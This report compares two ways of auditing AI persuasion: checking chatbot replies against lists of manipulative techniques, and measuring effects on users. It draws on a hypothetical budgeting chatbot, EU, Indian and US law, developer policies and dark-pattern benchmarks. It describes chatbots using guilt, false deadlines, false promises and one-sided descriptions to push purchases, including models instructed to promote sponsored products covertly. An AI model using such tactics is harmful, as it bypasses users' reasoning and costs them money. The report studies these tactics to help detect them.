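# Auditing AI persuasion: checking for listed techniques versus measuring effects on users

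## Two ways to check how an AI system influences its users

Auditing AI persuasion means checking whether an AI system influences its users in acceptable ways. There are two main ways to do this. In a technique audit, the auditor reads what the system writes and looks for tactics on a list, such as false urgency or appeals to guilt. In an effect audit, the auditor studies the users and measures how the system changes their beliefs, choices or wellbeing. A technique audit is easier because it needs little more than transcripts, while an effect audit usually needs people and time, so it matters whether a technique audit can replace an effect audit.

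Persuasion here means any attempt to change what someone believes or does through communication, whether or not it uses good reasons. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds. Rational persuasion relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits mental shortcuts or misrepresents information, which bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason about the choice. This is only a working definition, and real conversations mix the two kinds. The paper's example is a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits and also shames the client's body.

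A dark pattern is an interface or conversational design that steers users towards choices they would not otherwise make. A familiar example is a pre-ticked box that signs a shopper up for marketing emails.

### A budgeting chatbot

An imaginary budgeting chatbot has a free version that tracks spending and warns users when their balance runs low. A paid plan, at $6 a month, also moves money between accounts automatically, and the owner earns money only when users subscribe to it. A user writes that she has overdrawn her account three months in a row and asks what to do. She subscribes after the chatbot tells her that she is letting her family down, that the paid plan will fix the problem for good, and that the discount ends tonight.

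Businesses roughly like this exist. In a complaint against Cleo AI, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2025) described a personal finance app with plans at $5.99 and $14.99 a month. The FTC announced that Cleo had agreed to pay $17 million to settle allegations that it misled consumers about cash advances and made its subscription hard to cancel.

The technique auditor checks the chatbot's reply against a list of techniques. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, uses eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, othering and maligning, making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. The reply to the overdrawn user contains an appeal to guilt and probably a false promise. It also contains false urgency if the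 discount does not end tonight, but the auditor cannot learn that from the transcript. The usual summary figure, propensity, is the share of replies that contain at least one listed technique. If 120 of 1,000 replies do, propensity is 12%.

The effect auditor can learn very little from this one conversation, because the user might have subscribed anyway. The auditor needs a baseline for comparing users' outcomes, such as no AI at all or neutral information. Suppose the auditor randomly sends 1,000 users to the chatbot and another 1,000 to a plain page describing both versions, and 180 of the first group subscribe, compared with 100 of the second. The chatbot has then raised the subscription rate by 8 percentage points. Akbulut and colleagues report such differences as odds ratios, here 180/820 divided by 100/900, or about 2. This measures efficacy, which is how much the system changes users'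 beliefs or behaviour. Subscribing is not in itself a harm, so a careful auditor would also check for overdraft fees and regrets some months later.

### Four possible results

**The technique and the effect are both present** in the overdrawn user's case if subscriptions also rise across the whole group. Both audits catch it, but their findings don't show that the guilt and the false deadline caused the increase. Perhaps users subscribed because the chatbot explained the plan clearly, and the pressure added nothing or even lost a few sales. Testing that would require a second version of the chatbot with the pressure removed.

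Only a technique audit catches pressure that doesn't change what users do. For example, a user asks how to cut his grocery bill, and the chatbot suggests a weekly limit and adds that everyone serious about saving is already on the paid plan. Users ignore the remark, so subscriptions stay level with the baseline and the effect audit finds nothing. Clumsy pressure can also backfire. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment on website designs in which aggressive dark patterns provoked backlash and distrust, while subtle ones often went unnoticed.

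Measuring effects on users can reveal influence that a check for listed techniques misses. For example, a user asks a chatbot whether to take the paid plan or keep using a free spreadsheet. The chatbot describes the plan in five warm sentences fitted to her circumstances, and says of the spreadsheet only that it suits some people but takes discipline. The reply contains no false statements and no listed techniques, yet subscriptions double.

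*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,012 participants each chose an ebook from a catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the titles as sponsored. When participants used a search engine that put sponsored titles at the top, 22.4% chose one. When they used a chatbot instructed to promote those titles, 61.2% did. Only 26.8% did when the chatbot displayed sponsored titles first without promoting them, so most of the difference came from what the chatbot wrote. The strongest predictors of a sponsored choice were caveats about the other books and perfunctory descriptions of them. These are correlations, since the models picked their own tactics in each conversation.

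Neither tactic clearly fits any of the eight cues. El-Sayed and colleagues' longer list includes cherry-picking, which might cover the flat descriptions, so whether a tactic is "effect only" depends on the list. The tactics are also hard to see in a single reply. Salvi and colleagues measured them by comparing how a model described sponsored and unsponsored books, which an auditor can do only by knowing which books are sponsored. Their study doesn't fully match the spreadsheet case, because the chatbots also used superlatives and appeals to popularity, which many lists include. But when the researchers told the models to hide their intent, the models cut back on several tactics and 40.7% of participants still chose a sponsored book.

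An auditor who counts only subscriptions will also count those that result from good advice. Suppose the chatbot points out that a user pays $35 a month in overdraft fees and that a $6 plan would prevent most of them. She subscribes and is better off, but the auditor records the same kind of effect as in the spreadsheet case. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" rather than manipulative efficacy because a change of mind may come from honest argument, manipulation or both.

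A system can pass both audits. For example, a user asks what an overdraft is, the chatbot explains and mentions both versions with their prices, and subscriptions match the baseline. This result shows only that the auditor found none of the listed tactics and no effect on the measured outcomes during the measurement period.

### Process harm and outcome harm

Whether the ignored remark about serious savers matters depends on what counts as harm. El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish process harm, which lies in how the influence works on a person's reasoning, from outcome harm, which is what happens to the person or to others as a result. On their account, manipulation always carries process harm because it bypasses or overrides someone's judgement, and it may also lead to outcome harm. Rational persuasion carries no process harm but can still lead to outcome harm, for example if an AI system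 uses good arguments to convince someone to eat more healthily and that person then develops an eating disorder.

Technique auditors are therefore mostly looking for process harm, and effect auditors for outcome harm. El-Sayed and colleagues chose to concentrate on process, and gave five reasons:

- A chatbot can adjust its tactics reply by reply, and can persuade in steps too small to notice over a long exchange.
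- People agree more readily that manipulation is wrong than they agree about which outcomes are bad. Calorie counting helps one person reach a healthy weight and endangers another who is already underweight.
- Outcomes have many causes, so the process is easier to work on.
- Manipulation makes poor choices more likely, so reducing it should also reduce outcome harm.
- Technology companies had mostly attended to outcomes already.

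The fourth reason is a prediction. Whether it holds matters to someone who runs a technique audit to protect users' money, but not necessarily to someone who runs one because they think manipulation is wrong in itself. Akbulut and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the 2024 paper, tested this prediction and found that the frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict how much people were influenced.

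A count of techniques is also not a count of process harms. El-Sayed and colleagues rank deception and manipulative strategies as the riskiest and personalisation as the least risky, because tailoring an honest argument to a listener doesn't impair the listener's reasoning. If the budgeting chatbot mentions a user's own overdraft fees, that is personalisation, but it seems harmless.

### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

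An AI system can learn to manipulate people even if nobody designed it to. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes such manipulation by four features, and the two audits can examine some of these features much better than others.

A system has an incentive to influence people when doing so raises the reward it receives in training. The budgeting chatbot would have this incentive if the company trained it to maximise subscriptions, because persuading users to subscribe would raise its reward. If the company rewarded only accurate budgets, the chatbot would have no such incentive, however much the company profits from upgrades. Neither audit can reveal which is true, so the auditor would need to know how the company trained the chatbot. Even without the incentive, the chatbot could be manipulative, because a model can also pick up manipulative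 habits by imitating text from the internet.

Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent when one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective. This definition doesn't depend on consciousness and is meant to distinguish a systematic pattern from an accident. A technique auditor might find a hint of intent, for example if false deadlines appear only when users hesitate. But researchers have no agreed way to measure intent, and neither kind of audit establishes it.

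Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. A transcript shows whether the chatbot disclosed that its owner profits from upgrades, but not whether the user understood. An effect auditor can ask her, although Carroll and colleagues warn that the question itself may prompt a yes. Salvi and colleagues dealt with this by asking participants who reported bias to name the promoted books. Only 22.3% of those who had talked to the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias, but 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored. Among search users who reported bias, only 24.4% of the books named were sponsored, which is close to chance and supports the warning.

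Awareness also protects users less than one might hope. When Salvi and colleagues warned participants and labelled the sponsored books, 55.5% still chose one, not significantly below 61.2%. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on interfaces that help users detect dark patterns in AI conversations, cites similar findings that people who recognise manipulative design still report being influenced by it. An auditor therefore cannot assume that users who noticed the steering resisted it.

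Only an auditor who measures effects on users can detect harm in the sense of outcomes. Carroll and colleagues discuss a definition under which an action harms someone if, on balance, she would have been better off without it. To apply it, the auditor has to judge what would otherwise have happened. The person's earlier state is a poor guide, since people change without being manipulated, often for the better. The auditor also has to decide what "better off" means, which can't be settled by measurement.

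### Where the two methods came from

Both methods are older than today's chatbots. Harry Brignull, a user experience designer, coined the term "dark patterns" in 2010 and founded a website, now called Deceptive Patterns, to name and shame companies that used them. One early entry was forced continuity, in which a free trial turns into a paid plan. In *Dark Patterns*, an article for A List Apart, Brignull pointed out that such designs tend to win A/B tests, which compare how different users respond to different versions of a page. These tests measure effects well, but the effect they measure is sales, so a trick that increases sales gets a good score.

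Researchers soon began to build lists. Conti and Sobiesk published a taxonomy of malicious interface techniques in 2010. *Integrating Dark Pattern Taxonomies* (2024) reports that they drew on a year of collecting by 22 undergraduates and on input from about 75 people at a hackers' conference. *Defending Against the Dark Arts* (2023) gathered 69 types of dark pattern from eight works. Lists made large searches possible. According to *Dark patterns in e-commerce* (2022), Mathur and colleagues examined 11,286 shopping sites in 2019 and found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 (about 11%) of them.

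Work on chatbots brought benchmarks such as *DarkBench* (2025) and new categories. Shi and colleagues drew on earlier research and 482 reported incidents to define eleven kinds of chatbot dark pattern, most of them with a counterpart in interface design. For example, padding answers with needless follow-up questions corresponds to obstruction, and quietly favouring a brand corresponds to sneaking. They dropped the usual requirement that a designer meant to mislead, because a model's behaviour may be a by-product of training. Their definition depends instead on whether the chatbot steers people towards things "they might not otherwise adopt", which is an effect on users that reading transcripts cannot confirm.

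Research on interfaces was already divided between these two approaches. Gunawan, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging interdisciplinary methods for evidence collection in enforcement*, sorted 79 studies of dark patterns by method. In 36 of them, experts checked interfaces against a shared list, and another 14 were controlled experiments. Expert checks can identify patterns where they occur but take a lot of skilled labour, while experiments can identify causes but may be costly and unrealistic. Gunawan and colleagues also examined seven enforcement cases from the EU and the US, and inferred that regulators had relied on expert checks in all of them. In its decision against Facebook, the French data protection authority also cited a published finding that moving the "reject" button off the first screen of a cookie notice had raised acceptance by 23.1%.

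## What laws and company policies ask an auditor to show

Many rules on manipulation don't require a regulator to measure effects on people, which may be one reason expert checks are so common in enforcement. Some rules ban a named technique, so a screenshot or transcript can supply most of the evidence. Others depend on how a practice affects people's decisions, and several combine the two. Even in those, the effect that counts is usually the likely effect on a typical person, which a judge can decide without an experiment.

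### The EU's blacklist and general test

The EU's main law on sales practices is *Directive 2005/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2005), better known as the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. Its first annex lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances. One is falsely claiming that an offer will last only a very limited time in order to get the consumer to decide immediately. A regulator who proves that a trader did this doesn't have to show that it misled anyone.

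Practices outside the blacklist need a case-by-case assessment. Under the general test, a practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence (roughly, the care one can expect of an honest trader) and materially distorts the average consumer's economic behaviour, or is likely to. Material distortion means appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make one they wouldn't otherwise have made. The directive has separate tests for misleading practices and for aggressive ones, such as harassment and undue influence. These tests also depend on whether the practice is likely to change the consumer's decision.

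This isn't quite a request for an effect audit. The average consumer is a legal benchmark, someone reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect, and according to the preamble this is "not a statistical test". National courts judge for themselves how such a person would typically react. They can also stop a practice without proof of actual loss, intention or negligence. An authority could therefore win without a randomised experiment, although one would be useful evidence.

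The directive also lets courts and authorities check claims that a transcript can't verify, such as whether a discount really ends tonight. Unlike an outside auditor, they can require a trader to provide evidence for a factual claim, and can treat the claim as inaccurate if the evidence is missing or too weak.

### Platforms and financial contracts

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act bars online platforms, such as marketplaces and social networks, from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise materially distort or impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. It also names three practices on which the European Commission may issue guidelines: giving one option more prominence, repeatedly asking for a choice the user has already made, and making a service harder to leave than to join. These are only topics for guidance, so an auditor who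 finds one of these practices still has to argue that it violates the general ban.

The article also leaves a large gap. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the article excludes practices that the 2005 directive or EU data protection law already covers, and that it applies only to platforms. A budgeting chatbot that a company runs for its own customers probably isn't a platform.

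According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), a German court ruled in February 2025 on how strong the effect must be. The Higher Regional Court of Bamberg held that a design breaks Article 25 only if it impairs the free choice of a reasonably well-informed and observant user so much that the user changes their behavior in the way the operator wanted.

Article 16e of the EU's Consumer Rights Directive has applied nearly the same wording to online contracts for financial services since June 19, 2026. The EU required each member state to act against at least one of the same three practices, and Germany wrote all three into its law. Taylor Wessing advises financial firms to check the whole customer journey, but warns that the law doesn't define "material" and that nobody can yet predict with much confidence which designs the courts will reject. The budgeting chatbot's paid plan moves money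 between accounts, so it might count as a payment service and fall under this rule. The free version only tracks spending, so it probably wouldn't.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which would repeal the 2005 directive and re-enact its general test and blacklist as a regulation that applies directly in all 27 member states. Neither the European Parliament nor the Council has taken a position on the proposal yet.

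Article 10 would extend the ban on manipulative interfaces to every trader with an online interface. It would cover designs that are "likely to" deceive, manipulate or materially distort behaviour, so a regulator wouldn't need to measure an actual change in behaviour. A new blacklist of ten dark patterns would supplement the ban. Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, gives false claims of low stock, pre-ticked add-ons and nagging pop-ups as examples. Separately, a free trial could no longer turn into a paid plan unless the customer actively accepted, which would outlaw the forced continuity that Brignull's website catalogued.

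The proposal would also count continuing to use a service as a transactional decision, as Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. An auditor could then treat extra time spent with a chatbot as a relevant effect even if nobody bought anything. Article 17 covers features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use, including certain AI interactions. Companies would mostly have to let users turn these features off. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) criticises this approach for leaving people to protect themselves.

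### The EU AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act is harder to satisfy than any of these rules, because it requires a technique, a distortion of behaviour and a harm together. It has applied since February 2, 2025, and the Commission published guidelines on it two days later. Wiggin, a law firm, notes that the guidelines are not binding. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* stresses that a case must meet every one of the conditions:

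- **An AI system in circulation.** Someone must place the system on the market, put it into service or use it.
- **A technique.** The system must deploy subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones. Despite the word "purposefully", DLA Piper (2025) reads the guidelines as not requiring any human intent to deceive. It is enough that the system deploys the technique.
- **Material distortion, as an objective or an effect.** The guidelines take the meaning of this phrase from consumer law. Freshfields adds that an effect can count if it is merely likely.
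- **An impaired decision.** People must be appreciably less able to make an informed decision, and must therefore make one they wouldn't otherwise have made. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) reports that the guidelines look for a plausible causal link.
- **Significant harm.** The practice must cause such harm or be reasonably likely to. The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic.

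A technique audit can supply evidence for the second condition and an effect audit for the third and fourth. The harm condition needs other evidence, since a higher subscription rate doesn't show how badly anyone was harmed. Most ordinary sales pressure would probably not meet that condition. According to Privacy World, the guidelines treat dark patterns as manipulative techniques, but only where significant harm is likely.

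Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties under the Act. They can show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025. Signatories must assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, which the code describes as strategically distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The code does not list tactics such as false urgency. It mainly addresses what people could use a model to do. Searching ordinary customer transcripts would not reveal this, so an evaluator might need to instruct a model to manipulate people and measure how well it succeeds.

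### India and the United States

India relies much more on a list. In November 2023 its Central Consumer Protection Authority issued guidelines that name 13 dark patterns: false urgency, basket sneaking, confirm shaming, forced action, subscription traps, interface interference, bait and switch, drip pricing, disguised advertisements, nagging, trick questions, software billing traps and rogue malware. Confirm shaming includes using guilt to push someone towards a purchase. A note to the list describes its entries as guidance, so a match isn't automatically a violation, because different facts may call for different interpretations. In June 2025 the authority told online platforms to audit themselves for these patterns within three months, which amounts to an official request for technique audits.

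In the US, the FTC's 1983 policy statement treats a representation, omission or practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The test doesn't name any techniques. Lauren Willis notes in *Deception by Design* that federal law and most state laws don't require proof of intent, although records that show an intent to mislead are powerful evidence. The FTC's separate test for unfairness requires substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

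Some US states have also passed laws on companion chatbots, which hold long personal conversations with users. An early draft of California's SB 243 would have restricted rewards given at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do. Legislators dropped that clause, and the law, in force since January 2026, relies on measures such as break reminders for minors. Washington State's HB 2225, passed in 2026 and due to take effect in January 2027, lists engagement tactics in its protections for minors, including excessive praise designed to prolong use and simulated distress or guilt when a user tries to leave. An auditor can look for both in transcripts, but must also decide when praise becomes excessive.

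### Developers' own standards

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, barred a model from pursuing its own agenda by steering users. Their examples of steering were psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts, and selective emphasis or omission. The flat descriptions of unsponsored books in Salvi and colleagues' experiment would probably count as selective emphasis.

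Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, allows Claude to share evidence, give well-reasoned arguments, and appeal to emotion or self-interest when the appeal is accurate and relevant, but not to exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. It also describes influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign. Its standard for engagement is more about outcomes, in that people should return to Claude because it adds real value to their lives, as they would to a trusted friend, and not out of compulsion. An auditor can't establish from transcripts alone why people return.

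The September 2025 version of Google's Frontier Safety Framework instead sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A model reaches the threshold for harmful manipulation if it could systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. A model that used guilt in every reply could therefore stay below the threshold if its replies didn't change anyone's mind.

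Company standards can also matter in law. Under the 2005 directive, a trader that claims to follow a code of conduct may be misleading consumers if it breaks a commitment in that code. The commitment must be firm and verifiable, and the breach must be likely to change the average consumer's decision. A promise never to invent deadlines would be easier to enforce this way than a promise to care about users' long-term interests.

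| Standard | Status in December 2026 | Techniques named | Effect required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 directive, blacklist | In force | Yes | No |
| 2005 directive, other tests | In force | Broad types | Likely change in the average consumer's decision |
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | In force | Three, as topics for guidance | Deception, manipulation or material distortion |
| EU rule on financial contracts | Applies since June 2026 | One to three or more, by country | Similar to Article 25 |
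| Digital Fairness Act | Proposal | Ten | None for the list; likely effect for the general ban |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | In force | Broad types | Distortion as objective or effect, plus likely significant harm |
| General-Purpose AI Code | Voluntary | Broad types | Potential for large-scale distortion |
| India's guidelines | In force | Thirteen | No measured effect |
| US deception test | In force | No | Likely to mislead on a material point |
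| Washington's HB 2225 | From January 2027 | Yes | No measured effect |
| OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) | Company policy | A few | No |
| Anthropic's constitution (January 2026) | Company policy | Broad types | Real value to users, for engagement |
| Google's framework (September 2025) | Company policy | No | Capability for substantial change and severe harm |

### Willis's case for testing what customers understand

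Willis, a law professor, argues that the usual ways of proving deception are failing. She reasons that if deceiving customers is profitable, an algorithm that optimises only for profit will end up deceiving them, even if nobody at the company intends it. A regulator then has no incriminating emails to find and has to prove the deception from the company's materials.

The usual methods all begin with a single advertisement or screen. A judge or expert considers how a reasonable consumer would read it, or researchers show it to test subjects, ideally in a randomised experiment. Willis points out that a company can now produce thousands of versions and send each one to the people most likely to respond, when they are most likely to respond. Researchers can't easily find test subjects who match those people, and can't recreate the moment each version was sent. Even a representative sample of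 the versions would be too large to analyse.

Chatbots make the mismatch worse, because every conversation is a new version. A paid participant who pretends to be overdrawn is a poor substitute for a user who has been overdrawn for three months. But the number of versions is less of an obstacle now than when Willis was writing in 2020, because language models can label transcripts in bulk.

Her solution is to examine the customers, which she suggests courts could do in two ways under existing law. When customers hold false beliefs about facts material to a purchase, courts could presume that the business that profits probably caused those beliefs, and let the business show otherwise. Or they could treat profiting from customers' confusion as unfair, whatever caused it. In both cases a regulator would have to show what customers wrongly believed, but not which message misled them.

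Suppose 300 of 1,000 new subscribers to the budgeting chatbot wrongly believe that the paid plan refunds overdraft fees. Under the presumption, the company would have to show that the subscribers got this idea somewhere else. The company would also have a reason to find and correct the misunderstanding before a regulator did.

Willis had already proposed a more ambitious version in the 2015 article *Performance-Based Consumer Law*. Firms would have to show that enough of their customers understood the important costs, benefits and risks of what they had bought, or that customers were using a product suitably. Independent testers could question random samples of real customers. A company could choose its own designs as long as its customers met the standard.

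This would catch the deceptive chatbot whose tactics appear on nobody's list, but it would miss a chatbot that gets someone to subscribe by making her feel guilty about her family, if she understands the price and features. *Deception by Design* covers only deception, partly because society has no agreed line between fair persuasion and manipulation. A suitability standard might catch the purchase if it leaves the subscriber worse off, though a regulator would first have to decide what counts as suitable use of a budgeting plan.

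### The case for lists

A list avoids some of that difficulty because legislators decide in advance what to ban. The 2005 directive gives legal certainty as the reason for its blacklist, and only the practices on it are unfair without a case-by-case assessment. A designer can read the list before launching a product. This is fairer as well as more convenient, because a complicated development process can produce manipulative interfaces by accident, as Dickinson (2026) observes in *Dark Patterns and Consumer Protection Law for App Makers*. Under a comprehension standard, the designer might not learn that the product fails until thousands of people have bought it. Willis could reply that firms already test their designs on customers and could test for understanding too, but such testing is easier for a large company than for a small one.

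Lists also take less work to enforce. Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, argues that EU law often prohibits deceptive design already, but that the practices have spread because regulators must establish unfairness through complex legal assessments. She welcomes the proposed blacklist for its clear boundaries. In the consultation before the proposal, companies including Apple, Google and TikTok argued that existing law already addresses the harms, according to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. Both sides could be right about what existing law covers, and they would then disagree about whether regulators have the resources to enforce it.

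A list gives only partial certainty. An auditor can recognise a pre-ticked box at a glance, but the directive's item on false deadlines requires showing that a claim is false and was made for a particular purpose. The more a list depends on words like "excessive" or "misleading", the more it resembles a general test.

Lists also go out of date. Changing the 2005 blacklist requires revising the directive. Under the Digital Fairness Act, the Commission could add patterns itself more quickly through delegated acts, although the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog predicts disputes over how far that power can go. Sibony and colleagues welcome the power and would extend it to the whole blacklist, including offline practices. The proposal would also ban any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with its digital rules. That could help against companies that replace a banned pattern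 with a similar one, as firms have done after earlier bans.

### Three rules applied to the budgeting chatbot

If the budgeting chatbot operates in both India and the EU, India's guidelines, the 2005 directive and the AI Act would treat its reply to the overdrawn user quite differently. The reply appeals to guilt, promises to fix the problem for good and offers a discount that ends tonight.

In India, an auditor could classify the appeal to guilt as confirm shaming. The deadline would count as false urgency if the company's records showed that the discount continued past it. Neither finding would require data on subscriptions.

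Under the 2005 directive, a deadline that the company knew was false and used to rush her would automatically be unfair. The promise could be a misleading claim about results, and the company would have to produce evidence for it if an authority asked. The guilt isn't on the blacklist, so an authority would probably argue that the company exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair her judgement. That factor applies only if the trader is aware of the misfortune. She told the chatbot about her overdrafts, but perhaps no human at the company read the message, and the directive's text doesn't settle whether the chatbot's knowledge counts as the company's.

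The AI Act probably wouldn't apply. The false deadline looks like a deceptive technique, and a rise in subscriptions would help show distortion, but losing $6 a month is unlikely to be significant harm. The Act could apply if an auditor found that the plan's automatic transfers left many users unable to pay their rent.

The one-sided reply about the spreadsheet is harder to fit under India's list. The closest entry is interface interference, which covers highlighting some information and obscuring other information. An authority could try to extend it from screen layouts to prose. Under the directive, a presentation can mislead even if every fact in it is correct, and hiding a commercial motive can be a misleading omission. The doubling of subscriptions would be some of the best evidence available for a claim under the directive, although the company could answer that it was openly promoting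 its own product. A claim under the AI Act would again probably fail on the harm requirement.

An experiment can also help the company. If users ignored the chatbot's remark that everyone serious about saving had already upgraded, the company could use the flat subscription figures to argue that the remark was unlikely to change an average consumer's decision. Those figures would not be a defence if the chatbot had used a blacklisted false deadline.

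## Checking outputs against a list of techniques

To run a technique audit of the budgeting chatbot, an auditor would take six steps:

1. Choose a list of tactics, usually by adapting one that researchers have already published.
2. Define each tactic and write examples that qualify and examples that don't. An "appeal to guilt" might include any mention of the user's family, or only blame that the facts don't support.
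3. Collect conversations. A random sample of real ones shows how often a tactic occurs in normal use. Prompts designed to provoke a tactic find it with far fewer conversations, but the rate then depends on the prompts.
4. Label every reply. People can do this, but most recent benchmarks use an LLM judge, which is a language model instructed to decide whether a reply contains each tactic.
5. Check the labels. At least two people label the same sample independently, and the auditor compares the judge's answers with theirs.
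6. Report propensity and a separate rate for each tactic. A propensity of 12% could mean a lot of mild flattery or a lot of invented deadlines.

### Where the lists come from

Some lists draw on psychology. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) started from research on what makes people like and become attached to each other, and held listening sessions with more than 30 psychologists. That research links liking to self-disclosure, returned affection, agreement and flattery. The matching entries on their list are invented personal details, claims to have feelings, deference and unsolicited praise. The list also includes hiding that the chatbot is an AI and using hooks to prolong a conversation. It suits companion chatbots, but it has no entry for false deadlines or favoured brands, so it would miss much of the budgeting chatbot's sales pressure.

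Lists from propaganda research are older. In 1937 the Institute for Propaganda Analysis, an American organisation that taught the public to recognise propaganda, named seven devices, including name-calling, the bandwagon appeal ("everyone is doing it") and card stacking (presenting only the facts that favour one side). Two of Google DeepMind's eight cues, othering and pressure to conform, closely resemble entries on such lists. But the institute had speeches and leaflets in mind, and its devices don't cover a speaker that poses as a friend or remembers what someone said last week.

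Interface designers' lists are more useful for commercial tactics, although some entries don't apply to conversation. Gray and colleagues have merged several of these lists into a shared three-level classification, according to *SusBench* (2025), a test of whether AI agents fall for dark patterns on websites. *DarkBench* compares its own six categories with 16 interface patterns from Brignull's work, and rates four patterns as fully covered and three as partly covered. The nine it leaves out include fake urgency and confirmshaming, which it considers rare in chatbots, though it adds that confirmshaming might be common in models built to sell subscriptions. An auditor who used only the *DarkBench* categories on the budgeting chatbot's reply to the overdrawn user would miss both the guilt and the false deadline.

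Interface lists also leave out tactics that depend on a social relationship. In one of the 28 studies that Zinke-Wehlmann (2026) reviewed in *Generative Artificial Intelligence & Conversational Agents*, users complained of agents that played on their emotions, pushed or mothered them, or became passive-aggressive. The review also found that most tools for detecting dark patterns can't track an interface that changes during use, as a conversation always does.

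Incident reports can fill some of these gaps. When Shi and colleagues sorted reported incidents into published categories, they added a category only if several incidents from different sources showed the same behaviour. The six additions include posing as a licensed therapist, asking intimate questions without prompting and steering users politically. This method depends on somebody noticing an incident and reporting it, so it is unlikely to catch something as subtle as a lukewarm description of a free spreadsheet.

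### DarkBench

DarkBench uses 660 prompts designed to provoke dark patterns. The researchers wrote a description and some sample prompts for each category, had language models generate more, and reviewed the results. They sent each prompt once to 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral, and had three LLM judges label all 9,240 replies.

| Category | What the prompts ask for | Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge | GPT-4o as judge |
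|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking (changing the user's meaning) | A rewording or summary of an opinion | 49% | 66% | 79% |
| User retention | Friendship or emotional support | 49% | 73% | 77% |
| Harmful generation | Harmful content, such as an essay in favour of starvation diets | 56% | 50% | 55% |
| Anthropomorphism | The chatbot's personality or experiences | 18% | 40% | 35% |
| Brand bias | Comparisons of chatbots and AI companies | 15% | 19% | 29% |
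| Sycophancy | Agreement with conspiracy theories or pseudoscience | 4% | 8% | 13% |
| Average | | 32% | 43% | 48% |

The paper's headline figure of 48% matches only the GPT-4o judge's results. The Claude judge found a third fewer dark patterns in the same replies. The judges agreed more on which models were worse. All three gave the four Claude models the lowest overall rates. GPT-4o's rates ranged from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B.

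These figures don't measure how often chatbots manipulate people in everyday use, because the prompts are designed to elicit bad responses. In one prompt, a user asks the chatbot to talk every day because it seems friendly. Llama 3 70B replied that it would be delighted, while Claude 3 Opus said that as an AI it couldn't commit to that. The categories also vary in how closely they relate to manipulation. A chatbot that writes an essay praising starvation diets at a user's request may endanger readers, but it hasn't necessarily manipulated the user.

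### Later benchmarks and models released in 2026

*DarkBench+* (Liu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) extended the list to ten categories and tested nearly 40 models with 2,088 prompts in Chinese and English. The average rate was about 29% in English. GPT-4o showed brand bias in under 3% of its English replies, compared with 63% in the original DarkBench. Differences between the judges can't explain the whole gap, since even the most lenient of DarkBench's three judges put GPT-4o at 36%. Different prompts probably account for much of the rest, and OpenAI may also have changed the model between the two tests. An auditor therefore can't compare rates from different benchmarks.

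*DarkPatterns-LLM* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can recognise manipulation in text, as an LLM judge must. The researchers collected 401 examples in seven categories of harm and showed the harmful replies to six models. On average, the models identified 84.3% of physical harms but only 71.4% of harms to autonomy, the category that covers deception and coercive persuasion. The models were from 2024, and newer ones may do better. Because the models saw only harmful replies, the results don't show how often they would wrongly flag harmless ones.

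Another kind of test checks whether a model will try to persuade someone of something harmful when told to. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any such request, while GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never did on the most clearly harmful topics. Such tests are useful for an auditor worried about misuse, but they don't show which tactics a model uses with ordinary customers.

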